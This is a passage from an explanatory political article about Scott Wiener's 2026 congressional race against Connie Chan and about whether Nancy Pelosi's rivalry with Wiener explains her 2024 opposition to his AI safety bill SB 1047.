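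Later that month, Pelosi's daughter Christine said she preferred "forging my own path" and would seek Wiener's state Senate seat instead, The Daily Signal reported. That race is in 2028, according to KQED. The contest between her and Wiener that people had in mind in 2024 never took place.

Wiener nevertheless confirmed that the family had been a source of friction. In *Democrats’ internal fights sway the race to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, a CNN report from spring 2026, Dovere wrote that Wiener acknowledged a relationship that had started strong but become "a little bit strained". The strain grew as Wiener made clear that he would run without waiting for Pelosi to announce her retirement and would not step aside for Christine. Dovere did not say when Wiener first made this clear.

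Pelosi's office said in November that she did not plan to endorse anyone, but in May 2026, two weeks before the primary, she endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. "I know this district, I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said in a video that CalMatters (2026) quoted. Axios' *Nancy Pelosi backs Connie Chan in high-stakes congressional race* (2026) connected the choice to Pelosi's long record of expanding women's representation. A Pelosi ally gave Dovere a similar explanation and added that Pelosi liked Chan and saw her as a political player like herself.

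Pelosi's endorsement probably helped Chan, who had been level with a third candidate, Saikat Chakrabarti, in the contest for second place. In the preliminary primary results, Wiener led with 41 per cent, Chan had about 29 and Chakrabarti had 15, according to *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026). Pelosi then held large fundraisers for Chan, got her endorsements from allies in Congress and lent her a senior adviser. Wiener complained that "Nancy has basically taken over Connie's campaign," a remark The Daily Wire repeated from Politico.

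AI came up often in the campaign, but the 2024 argument mostly did not. In August Pelosi attacked Wiener's campaign over a parody chatbot that imitated Chan and answered no to every question. She called it "a gross misuse of AI", and Wiener removed it and apologised, according to the San Francisco columnist Nevius. By the autumn both candidates wanted tighter rules. In their debate they clashed over who would regulate AI most aggressively, according to *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026).

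Chan also questioned Wiener's independence because Public First Action had supported him with more than $3 million, according to *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026). The nonprofit favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Wiener answered that the group supported him because he had been the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 had accused Pelosi's side of serving technology money. Chan, Pelosi's candidate, was making a similar accusation against Wiener, the bill's author.

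Wiener won the San Francisco congressional race. Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, when she trailed by 44.5 to 55.5 per cent in the latest count (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). By December, Wiener was discussing how to repair his relationship with Pelosi (Focal News, 2026, *Scott Wiener*).

### Why the 2026 feud does not settle the motive

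Three detailed accounts of Pelosi's hostility to Wiener do not give SB 1047 as a reason. Dovere and Nevius both cited his early campaign launch and Christine's prospects. An August 2026 column for the Hoover Institution cited the same reasons, along with Pelosi's reported wish for a woman to hold the seat. Coverage of the race that mentioned SB 1047 treated it as part of Wiener's record. Newsroom America, summarising an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review after his victory, said he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 but did not mention that Pelosi had opposed SB 1047.

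The campaign makes the rivalry theory somewhat more plausible, since Pelosi showed that she was prepared to work hard against Wiener. But even if she had opposed SB 1047 purely on its merits in 2024, she would still have had every reason reporters gave for opposing him in 2026: he had entered the race before she was ready to leave, he had stood in her daughter's way, and she wanted a woman to succeed her. Her conduct in 2026 is about what we would expect under either explanation, so it does little to show which is right.

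Wiener launched his campaign in October 2025, more than a year after Pelosi published her August 2024 statement, so the launch cannot have caused it. His ambition was already well known by the time of the statement, so an earlier version of the quarrel could have influenced her, and the strain he described to CNN may have begun that early. No evidence from 2024, such as a message or the account of an aide who took part in the decision, has become public to show that the quarrel affected her position on the bill.
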